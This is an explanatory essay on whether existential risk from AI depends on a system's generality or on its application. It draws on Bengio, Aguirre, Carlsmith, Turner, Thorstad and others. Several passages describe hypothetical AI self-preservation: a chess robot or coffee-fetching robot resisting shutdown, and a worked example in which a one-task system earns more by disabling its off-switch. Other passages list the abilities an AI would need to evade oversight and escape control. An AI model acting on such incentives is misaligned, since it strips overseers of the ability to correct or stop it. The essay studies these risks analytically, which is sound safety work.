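# Whether existential risk from AI depends on how general a system is or on what it is used for

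## What "narrow", "general" and "existential risk" mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems will cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. For example, people might survive but permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them.

People who assess existential risk from AI often sort systems into two groups. The first is task tools, such as programs that play chess, read medical scans or predict the shapes of proteins. The second is general conversational models such as ChatGPT, which will attempt almost anything a user can describe. A common view is that the tools are safe and the danger comes from the conversational models. Whether this division matches the actual risk depends on where the risk comes from, and there are two broad answers.

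One answer is that existential risk depends on a system's generality, meaning the breadth of tasks and domains in which it performs competently. A system that can only play chess cannot deceive an engineer or rent a server, however well it plays. The rival answer is that risk depends on a system's application, meaning what people use it for and the access and authority they give it. On that view, a narrow program with command of a weapons network could be more dangerous than a broad one that helps children with homework. If risk depends on generality, regulators can largely leave narrow systems alone and watch the broad ones, but if it depends on application, they have to look at each deployment, because the same model may be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Both answers could be partly right, since a broader system has more dangerous applications open to it.

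### Routes to an existential catastrophe

Most of the harm that AI can do is far less severe than an existential catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review of the evidence by 96 experts, gives biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations as examples of what can go wrong with narrow systems. These harms are serious but leave humanity's future intact. An existential catastrophe would require some further mechanism, and the usual candidates are loss of control, misuse and a gradual weakening of institutions.

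Loss of control is the best known. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This includes systems that actively undermine the people overseeing them, as well as people gradually handing over decisions until they cannot take them back. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is in the next several years. Some find it implausible, some expect it, and some think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Leading AI executives and researchers have nonetheless signed a statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

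Misuse means that people deliberately do harm with an AI system's help. Biological weapons are the standard worry. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The system needs no goals of its own for this to happen. The risk depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the system than without it.

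Institutions can also weaken slowly. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AI that could replace people, warns that advanced AI could concentrate power in a few companies or governments, quickly automate much mental work and disrupt how societies establish what is true. Bengio, Clare and colleagues treat labour market disruption and the erosion of people's ability to make informed choices as systemic risks, which arise from wide deployment across society. A society could recover from all of this, but such changes matter here as risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely or worse without directly causing it. For example, a government whose citizens cannot agree on basic facts will probably handle a pandemic or an arms race badly.

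Generality could be decisive for one of these routes and nearly irrelevant to another, because they require different kinds of system. Loss of control, at least in its active form, seems to require a system that acts and can get around the people in its way. Misuse requires a useful system and a malicious person. Weakening institutions requires a system that reaches very many people, but that system may be quite specialised. One example is the addictive feed algorithms that *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, lists among existing problems.

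### Breadth, interface, autonomy and skill

The contrast between a task tool and a conversational model conflates four properties that can vary separately: how many kinds of task a system can do, how people interact with it, how much it does without direction, and how well it performs.

Interface is the easiest property to separate from generality. Aguirre lists the voice assistants Siri and Alexa as narrow AI, although people talk to them. Conversely, some models for robots and for molecules do many different jobs without holding conversations. People associate conversation with breadth largely because the best-known broad systems take instructions in ordinary language.

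Autonomy is also distinct from breadth. A robotic lawn mower works alone but does only one job, whereas a chatbot with no access to other software can discuss any subject but can't take any action beyond replying. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can also execute trades worth millions of dollars. Both could have the same knowledge of markets. The first is usually called a tool, because it leaves action to a person, and the second is called an agent, because it chooses and carries out actions itself.

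A system's skill is also separate from its generality. The best chess programs beat every human player but can only play chess, while a small language model will try to answer almost any question and answer many of them badly. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed rating performance, generality and autonomy on separate scales to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

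A system's generality depends on the range of things it can do once trained, even if it was trained on a single task. Some people have called language models narrow because they learn in large part by predicting words. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training on this one task produces a surprisingly general system.

### What counts as general-purpose

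The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to an agreed reference. Members of the advisory panel for its first edition were nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. In the report, Bengio defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide range of tasks, and narrow AI as AI specialised for one task or a few very similar ones. The definition doesn't depend on whether a system can hold a conversation. A system that handles only one kind of data, such as speech, text or images, is general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks with that data.

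The definition separates models from systems. A model is the mathematical engine, and a system is the product that people build around one or more models. For example, GPT-4 was a model, and the ChatGPT app was a system. A model is general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so, and it remains general-purpose when someone adapts it to a narrower set. A system is general-purpose if it runs on such a model. Under this definition, a delivery company's chatbot that discusses only late parcels is a general-purpose system if it runs on a general-purpose model, even though its application is narrow.

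Bengio counts a system as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks, even within a single domain such as structural biology, the study of the shapes of biological molecules. The list of advanced general-purpose AI therefore includes AlphaFold 3, a structure-prediction model from Google DeepMind, alongside GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bengio and colleagues kept this classification in 2026, explaining that models that learned to predict protein structure can also be used to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design cyclic peptides, which are ring-shaped chains of amino acids. Their examples of general-purpose AI also include Evo 2, a model for biology, as well as image generators, robot-control models and coding agents.

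Others classify the same family of models differently. Aguirre puts AlphaFold under narrow AI, in the same row as chess programs, and Tegmark and colleagues use the 2021 version as their example of a system without generality. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between versions, since AlphaFold 3 handles more kinds of molecule. But the reasoning that Bengio and colleagues give would apply to the earlier version too, because it also predicts protein structure. These writers disagree about what counts as one task. Finding a binding site could be a different task from predicting a shape, or a new use of the same task, and the number of "distinct tasks" depends on that choice. Laws draw the boundary between narrow and general AI in other ways.

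Bengio's report leaves narrow systems out of its scope. The stated reasons are that general-purpose AI had advanced fastest and that researchers had studied its risks less. The exclusion doesn't imply that narrow systems are safe. Bengio writes that narrow AI "can pose significant risks" and that other forums already deal with cases such as lethal autonomous weapons.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

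The Singapore Consensus, which sets out research priorities in AI safety and grew out of an April 2025 conference, includes a diagram from Aguirre's essay. Its three overlapping circles represent autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at tasks). AGI sits where all three overlap, and Aguirre suggests reading its initials as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence".

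According to Tegmark and colleagues, risk generally rises with each property. AlphaFold has high intelligence in protein folding but lacks autonomy and generality, while a robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. They describe both as "easy to control". A hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms any human driver has both high autonomy and high intelligence, but they write that it "poses a negligible loss-of-control risk due to low generality". Systems with all three properties are the hardest to control. Tegmark and colleagues therefore propose three kinds of safety research, each aimed at removing one property. Developers could build systems with minimal agency, remove risky knowledge from a system so that it stays within a domain, or limit how capable it becomes.

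The car is the most useful example in the scheme because it isolates the effect of generality. It is highly skilled, acts alone and moves at speed among people, but its narrowness is supposed to reduce the risk of losing control of it almost to nothing. Tegmark and colleagues present this as an illustration, without further argument or testing. Evidence from real systems could support or undermine the claim.

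Aguirre's essay gives what is probably the reasoning behind it. It says that narrow AI has predictable scope and behaviour even when its results surprise everyone. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. The scope of general-purpose AI is unpredictable. GPT-4 learned to generate text and turned out to have many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Tegmark and colleagues think a system would need certain abilities to escape control, including persuasion, evading oversight, gaining money and computing power, cyberattacks and AI research. A system doesn't gain any of these by learning to drive, however well it drives. A car without them can crash, perhaps terribly, but it has no obvious way to stop people from switching it off and keeping it off.

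This is plausible but weaker than it looks, because Aguirre also calls predictable scope "just another way to define narrow AI". If narrow means predictable, narrow systems stay within their scope by definition, and the whole difficulty is finding out which real systems are narrow. If narrow is instead defined by breadth of tasks, whether systems with few tasks behave predictably is an open factual question.

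The claim also concerns only loss of control, so it doesn't cover an attacker taking over a fleet of such cars. Aguirre is more cautious about risk as a whole in Keep the Future Human. Systems with two of the three properties, Aguirre writes, carry higher risk than systems with one and will need "major efforts to manage". Being a tool does not make a system inherently safe either, and Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

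If a company adapted the car's driving software from a general-purpose model, the car would be a general-purpose system under the International AI Safety Report's definition, even if it could only drive. It is not clear whether the Singapore example relies on low generality in what a system does or in the model it was built from.

The three circles also omit what a system can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, generality, goal complexity (roughly, how far a system can break a large aim into smaller ones and balance them) and efficacy. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. The grades run from E.0, for a system that can only observe, to E.5, for one with comprehensive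 control of a physical environment, such as a controller of critical infrastructure. Intermediate control of a mediated environment and limited control of a physical one are both E.3.

Some grades look odd. Complete command of a simulation also earns E.3, so a perfect player of computer games would get the same grade as a machine with limited powers in a hospital ward. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their judgements heuristics and expect the weights to need adjusting. Their main point still holds, however, because efficacy depends partly on the setting, and the profile of a single model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools. This supports the view that risk depends on what a system is used for, although the argument is conceptual and not based on accident records.

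### Five example systems

Five kinds of system will serve as examples. They resemble real systems, including four that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled: the Go program AlphaGo, a Waymo driverless car, ChatGPT-3.5 as a stand-alone chatbot, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence in its domain | Converses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Complete on the board, none elsewhere | Very low | Superhuman | No |
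| Protein-design model | Low: a person decides what to make | Disputed: one field, perhaps many tasks | High | No |
| Driverless car | High on the road | Low | High; superhuman in the Singapore example | Not as its function |
| Chatbot | Low: it answers and the user acts | High | High but uneven | Yes |
| General coding agent | High: it edits files and runs programs | High | High, above all in software | Yes |

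The chess engine is a less simple case than it seems, because it chooses every move without help. Aguirre accordingly refers to "narrow superhuman agents" in games such as chess and Go. Elsewhere in the essay, he lists AlphaGo among systems that are capable but narrow and very controllable, which seems to disregard its autonomy. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the engine chooses freely within the game but its moves have no effect outside it unless somebody arranges for them to.

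The protein-design model is a biological design tool, a specialised model that learns from biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. It outputs information, such as an amino acid sequence, which affects the world only once a laboratory makes the molecule. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, its environment is mediated. Its generality is uncertain, like AlphaFold's, because it depends on how finely one divides structural biology into tasks.

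A driverless car acts directly on the physical world. A car at level 4 on the standard scale of vehicle automation does all the driving under specific conditions, without a driver stepping in. Waymo took more than a decade to launch its first driverless taxi service, in Phoenix, and its cars still relied on occasional help from remote operators in late 2024, according to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*.

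The chatbot and the coding agent may run on the same model. Claude Code, for example, is a coding agent whose models also answer questions in a chat window. The agent is allowed to read and change files, run programs and work through many steps with little supervision, which puts it closest of the five to the overlap of all three circles. Comparing these two therefore holds the model fixed and varies the application. Comparing the chess engine with the car does something similar for narrow systems, since each does one thing but only the car can physically injure someone.

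If existential risk depends on how general a system is, the chatbot and the coding agent should pose similar risk, and much more than the other systems. If it depends on what a system is used for, the chatbot could pose less risk than the protein-design model or the car, depending on who uses each one and what they have connected it to.

### Generality as a matter of degree

Entries such as "low" and "high" hide a dispute over whether there is any line between narrow and general systems. "We don't think AI can be separated into 'general' and 'not general,'" wrote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who are sceptical about existential risk from AI, in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Understanding AI quotes at length. In their account, generality has increased in steps. The earliest computing devices did a single job, such as tabulating a census. With general-purpose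 computers, people could write new software for each job instead of building a new device. With machine learning, they could assemble a dataset and choose a suitable learning algorithm instead of writing the software. With pretrained language models, users no longer need even the dataset and can describe the task in plain English. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know how many steps remain.

In line with the application answer, they conclude that policymakers should target specific threats, for example by tightening security at laboratories that could make dangerous viruses, and focus less on limiting models. In 2025 they extended the argument to AGI. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, summarised their view that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, since AI's effects will depend on how the technology spreads over a long period. Their 2024 judgement that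 AI was "not very high up on the ladder yet" is now dated, though their argument for continuity does not depend on it. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and agents that complete programming tasks by themselves.

Both camps accept that generality is a matter of degree. Aguirre, who thinks generality is one of the three ingredients of catastrophe, describes the categories in the essay as points along continuous spectra. The camps disagree about what follows from this. The danger of a crash rises with speed, although no single speed separates safe driving from unsafe. Risk from AI could likewise depend on generality, and even rise steeply somewhere along the scale, without a sharp line between narrow and general systems. But the lack of a sharp line does count against inferring that a system must be safe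 because it is labelled "narrow". Anyone who relies on the narrowness of a protein-design model or a driverless car has to say how narrow it is, how they counted its tasks, and which route to catastrophe its narrowness is supposed to block.

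## Whether seeking power requires a general system

The idea that people could hardly lose control of a driverless car assumes that a system must be general to resist the people in charge of it. According to an older argument, a narrow system could resist them too. The usual example is a robot that only plays chess.

### Instrumental convergence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early case for it in *The basic AI drives* (2008), where he argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and try to acquire resources.

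In a talk on the same subject, posted online as *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), Omohundro said that even a chess robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took great care. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) explains that if the goal is to play good chess, and a robot that is off plays no chess, then the robot should try to stay on. By the same logic, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot would resist a change that made it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* includes a similar thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee disables its off-switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

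The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent that doesn't value its own survival has a reason to preserve itself if its goal extends some way into the future, because it can usually do more for that goal if it is still around.

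Even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek power. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32. As long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do, it would keep acquiring resources to check again. Bostrom also imagines an agent that calculates digits of pi and would turn against humanity if it expected to calculate more digits that way.

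These agents have narrow goals but broad abilities, so in the terms used so far they are general-purpose systems with narrow applications. Bostrom has in mind a superintelligence that reasons far better than any human, and a machine that can seize the world's resources to calculate pi must be competent at many things besides arithmetic. To resist being turned off, the chess robot would have to represent the fact that people can turn it off, and it would need some means of stopping them. An ordinary chess engine has neither. Having only one goal therefore does not make a system safe, but instrumental convergence has much less bearing on systems that are competent at only one thing.

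### The power-seeking theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states, its actions affect which state comes next, and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

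POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the starting state s, V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much reward at each step counts relative to the step before. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent did not choose, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

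A small example shows why staying on tends to be better for an agent than shutting down. Suppose an agent will end up in one of four states and stay there. Shutting down leads to one of them, while staying on lets it choose among the other three. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each state is equally likely to be the best. An agent that cares only about where it ends up should therefore stay on in three cases out of four, even though nobody gave it a preference for survival. If staying on offered 99 states instead of three, shutting down would be best only one time in a hundred.

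The measure of power gives a matching result. If each end state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of a single draw, and a position with a choice of three end states has power 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be drawn independently. Suppose the reward is 10 for the shutdown state and 1, 2 and 3 for the other states. An agent with these rewards should shut down. But the four rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to a state that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose one action keeps open a relabelled copy of everything that another action offers, and the environment meets certain conditions. Then, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the action with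 more options as favour the one with fewer.

The proof does not depend on how many tasks a system can perform. One example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player. A dead player can reach no further outcomes, while a living one can still reach thousands, so for most possible reward functions the best policy avoids immediate death. The theorem therefore covers a program that plays only Pac-Man, which is about as narrow as a system can be. But the power in this example is limited to the game. The computer's off switch is not part of the game, so the result has no bearing on whether the program would resist being switched off.

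The theorem also covers only optimal policies in finite environments, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. An action that leads to more power is not always the better choice. In one of their examples, an action leads to a position with power 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

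The proof about shutdown also applies to any other single end state. If a robot could come to rest in many places, the centre of the room will seldom be the best of them. Systems appear to have a drive to survive partly because any one outcome among many, including shutdown, is unlikely to be the best.

### A one-task system with an off-switch

We learn little about a particular system by counting possible rewards, but we can calculate its incentive directly. Suppose a system has one task and earns 1 point per round for doing it. After each round, its operators switch it off with probability 0.2, and once off it earns nothing. The system can disable the switch at the start. If it does, it earns no point in the first round, but its operators can't switch it off after that round or any later one.

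If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total over n rounds is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, or 5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ). If it disables the switch, it earns n − 1.

| Rounds | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.44 | 2 | Leave |
| 4 | 2.95 | 3 | Disable |
| 10 | 4.46 | 9 | Disable |

Leaving the switch alone never earns more than 5 points on average, however long the run, while disabling it earns another point for every extra round. Over ten rounds, the system would earn more by disabling the switch even if it had to give up five rounds' points to do so instead of one.

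If the system has no action that disables the switch, the incentive disappears because the system has no choice to make. The system also needs a model of what the action does. If its model leaves out the operators, it will predict ten points from carrying on and nine from tampering, so it will leave the switch alone and earn 4.46 on average. Trial and error could replace a model, but only if the system had practised in a setting where it could tamper with the switch.

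A long horizon matters as well. Three rounds are too few to make disabling the switch worthwhile, and heavy discounting has the same effect as a short run. If the rounds go on indefinitely but each counts for only half as much as the one before, leaving the switch alone is worth 1.67 and disabling it is worth 1. If each counts for nine tenths as much, leaving it alone is worth 3.57 and disabling it is worth 9. Disabling becomes the better choice when each round counts for more than about 0.69 times as much as the one before.

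The number of tasks makes no difference. The calculation is exactly the same for a system that has a hundred tasks and earns 1 point per round from whichever comes up. The incentive to seek power comes from the combination of available actions, a model of their effects and a long time horizon.

A chess engine can't resist being switched off, because its actions are moves, its model covers only the board, and its horizon is the end of the game. But people can give a system that does only one job the actions, model and horizon it would need to resist. For example, a program that only keeps a company's servers running might be rewarded for uptime over months and have permission to change which processes can stop which others. Blocking its own shutdown could then increase its reward, and that incentive would come from the access and objective the company gave it. This supports the view that risk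 depends on a system's application. The example is still far from a catastrophe, because an engineer who notices the problem can pull out a cable, and the program's model doesn't cover how to stop an engineer.

### What breadth adds

Someone who thinks that generality is the danger can accept the whole example and reply that the features it describes tend to come with generality. General systems usually know more about the world, can use more kinds of tools and are given longer jobs. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the most careful account of which abilities matter. It sets out a six-step argument that AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness could permanently disempower humanity by 2070 if they have the wrong objectives. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, put the probability at about 5%, and raised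 it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Carlsmith counts a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, hacking and persuasion. He deliberately does not require AGI. Superb chess playing would not be enough, but a system that was superhuman at hacking alone might qualify, because the condition depends more on which tasks a system can do than on how many.

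Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It requires hardly any generality. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner, as well as MuZero, which learns a model of a game to plan its moves. He tentatively includes various self-driving cars. Writing a business plan on request doesn't make a language model an agentic planner, because the model isn't using the plan to choose its own actions.

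Strategic awareness is more demanding. The models a system plans with must be broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo fails because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too, because they seem to combine simple route planning with short-term predictions about traffic.

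Of the three conditions, only strategic awareness clearly requires breadth, in the form of broad knowledge. A system could know a great deal about people, computers and institutions and still do only one job, such as trading shares. Carlsmith raises a related objection, that the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI "too easily runs together" the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them.

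This supports the claim about the driverless car better than Tegmark and colleagues did. A car that cannot represent its operators' power over it cannot plan to escape that power. But the support would weaken if the driving software ran on a general-purpose model trained on internet data.

Carlsmith expects developers to have strong incentives to build systems that meet all the conditions, mainly because planning and an understanding of the situation are useful in so many jobs. Training methods may also lead developers to build such systems. The most efficient way to automate many tasks, especially where data is scarce, could be to train one broad system and then adapt it to each task. It is also hard to prevent a system trained on vast amounts of online text from learning about its own situation, even if its job doesn't require that knowledge. Planning could even develop in a system trained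 only to predict text.

Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, and highly specialised systems may need less of both. People have often been wrong when they predicted that AI would need a certain ability for a task because humans use it. The general coding agents of 2026 plan and act over many steps, which fits the expectation that planning would be useful, but they do not show that every valuable job needs it.

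Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because other failures are easier to contain. Systems that do not seek power can do a lot of harm, but the harm is "more easily limited by the power they already have", and these systems will not resist correction. That limit is low for a chess engine but very high for a narrow system to which people have already given a great deal of power, such as control of weapons. In such cases, the application directly affects the risk, whether or not the system seeks power.

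### From useful power to catastrophe

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence can support the conclusion that even very general systems pose an existential risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that other writers tend to merge. The first is that power would help with many goals, the second is that many intelligent agents will actually pursue it, and the third is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, which is the strongest. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too.

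Carlsmith considered a similar objection from human behaviour and thought it only partly reassuring. Most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Their restraint depends on the effort and risk involved and the opportunities they have, as well as on their values. A very capable system might face less effort and risk and have better opportunities.

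In the off-switch example, the system tampers because its reward counts only points for the task. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 5 points for tampering. Over ten rounds, disabling the switch now earns 4 points and leaving it alone earns 4.46, so the system leaves it alone. Over eleven rounds the totals are 5 and 4.57, so the system tampers. A fixed penalty therefore prevents tampering only when the task is short enough, while an absolute bar would prevent it at any length. Whether Thorstad's bank example carries over to AI thus depends partly on whether enough reward can outweigh a system's other values or whether those values rule out some actions entirely.

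Thorstad also objects to the way Turner and colleagues count states. In the four-state example, staying on is the best choice three times out of four because shutdown counts as a single state. Suppose shutdown is replaced with nine states that the system can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The best of the twelve end states is then one of the nine harmless ones with probability 3/4. Thorstad calls this kind of network Dreamland.

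If the theorem predicts behaviour well, designers could remove the danger by offering systems a Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, the number of states doesn't predict behaviour, and the theorem doesn't support the conclusion about shutdown either. The same difficulty arises in counting AlphaFold's tasks.

Counting possible reward functions also doesn't show that a particular system is likely to have a bad one. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would not make Thorstad more likely to choose a life of crime. Training is also far from a random draw from the possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues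 concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage power-seeking.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis and finds a limited truth in it. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. A destroyed agent has only one distribution left, and it could usually have had the same one by surviving and doing nothing, so survival usually adds options without removing any. If nobody knows an agent's goals, but it always picks whatever best serves them on average, it is more likely than not to choose survival over destruction.

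But options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give an agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out the outcome it likes least and leaves the others with a chance of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the chance of its favourite to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an average of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The better option depends on the agent's goals, so someone who knows nothing about them cannot predict the choice.

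Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome would help with almost any goal. It may predict little when many agents have comparable power and trying to gain more is risky. Bostrom made a similar qualification about agents that compete with others of similar power. This supports the view that generality matters, because a protein-design model has no prospect of gaining absolute power by its own efforts, whereas a system that was superhuman at strategy, research and persuasion might have one.

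Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, accepts that some goals are convergent but does not think power-seeking is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could reduce those options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney quotes Gallow's further complaint that if power is defined so that it is useful by definition, say as an ability to achieve one's ends without any downside, the thesis becomes easy to establish but uninteresting.

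Tarsney replies that the formal results are still informative, because they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain more power. But an agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing it. If a group of friends would go along with whatever toppings any one of them suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. To conclude that an agent gaining power would disempower others, one must also show that their aims conflict, which neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues claim to have proved.

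These objections count against predicting what an unknown future system will do from the fact that it has goals alone. They don't undermine the off-switch example, because its reward, actions and odds are all known.

One of Thorstad's arguments suggests that breadth could even make systems safer. Researchers have trained agents that learned the wrong goal. One learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests, and another harvested trees so fast that it caused deforestation in a new environment. Thorstad points out that many such examples rely on very simple systems. A language model that has learned from text on nearly every subject can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Thorstad also tried a scenario of Russell's on GPT-4o, asking it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours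 to speed up its research, GPT-4o refused and gave the right moral reasons.

Carlsmith had already distinguished understanding a goal from pursuing it, which weakens this argument. A capable system will probably understand what people want, because that understanding makes it more capable, but it may not act on that understanding. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is good evidence that it understands the goal but weak evidence of what an agent built on it would do, which tests of systems in action show more directly. Still, Thorstad's argument does point to a danger of narrowness, since an agent that knows nothing outside its task cannot notice that it has misread the task.

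### Flaws outside the trained domain

Some sceptics accept that AI systems might have reasons to seek power but doubt that they would be any good at it. People who expect a catastrophe stress how hard it is to build a system with no inclination to kill or enslave humanity. The sceptics answer that it is also very hard to build one capable of conquering the planet, so developers may well learn to build harmless systems first. They add that a failed rebellion before then would serve as a warning and lead to tighter controls.

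They think that target is so small because training removes the flaws that hurt a system's performance at its job and leaves the others. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories did not hurt his chess. A system could likewise excel in its own domain and make many mistakes outside it. Nobody would have trained it to take over, and it could hardly practise doing so.

This argument is convincing for narrow systems. A driverless car is not trained to raise money or deceive a security team, so its training would not correct its errors at those tasks. The argument is much weaker for general systems, because a takeover would draw on skills that companies want to buy, including strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity and running large organisations. Training for those jobs would remove many of the relevant flaws. General-purpose models also tend to improve in many areas at once, as they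 did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. And a system could win despite having some flaws, since its opponents have flaws too.

Defenders of the bullseye argument reply that specialists will keep beating generalists, so an AI trying to take over would have to outdo the best people and the best specialised systems in every area that mattered. They may be right about specialists, but developers can combine specialised systems. Carlsmith describes how a company might automate its chief executive's long-term planning with several programs. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. Together they plan strategically to raise the company's earnings, though no single program does so.

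## The debate over tools and agents

In Carlsmith's example of the automated chief executive, the last program hands the plan to other systems, which carry it out. If it instead showed the plan to a human manager and stopped there, the same programs would together be a tool rather than an agent. Some people think this change alone could make very capable AI much safer.

The best-known version of the idea comes from a dispute between Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent. His example of an alternative was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can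 change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking the user into following it would advance.

Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and other good options. Programmers can usually separate calculating from acting. For example, IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its leading answers with a score for each. Karnofsky concluded that a "tool-AGI" was possible and should be the "default picture" of how AGI would work.

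Whether a system is a tool or an agent is a separate matter from how broad it is:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Google Maps, protein-design model | Driverless car |
| General | Chatbot | General coding agent |

Karnofsky's claim concerns the bottom row. He thought that people could have nearly all the benefits of a general system without letting it act.

### How little separates them

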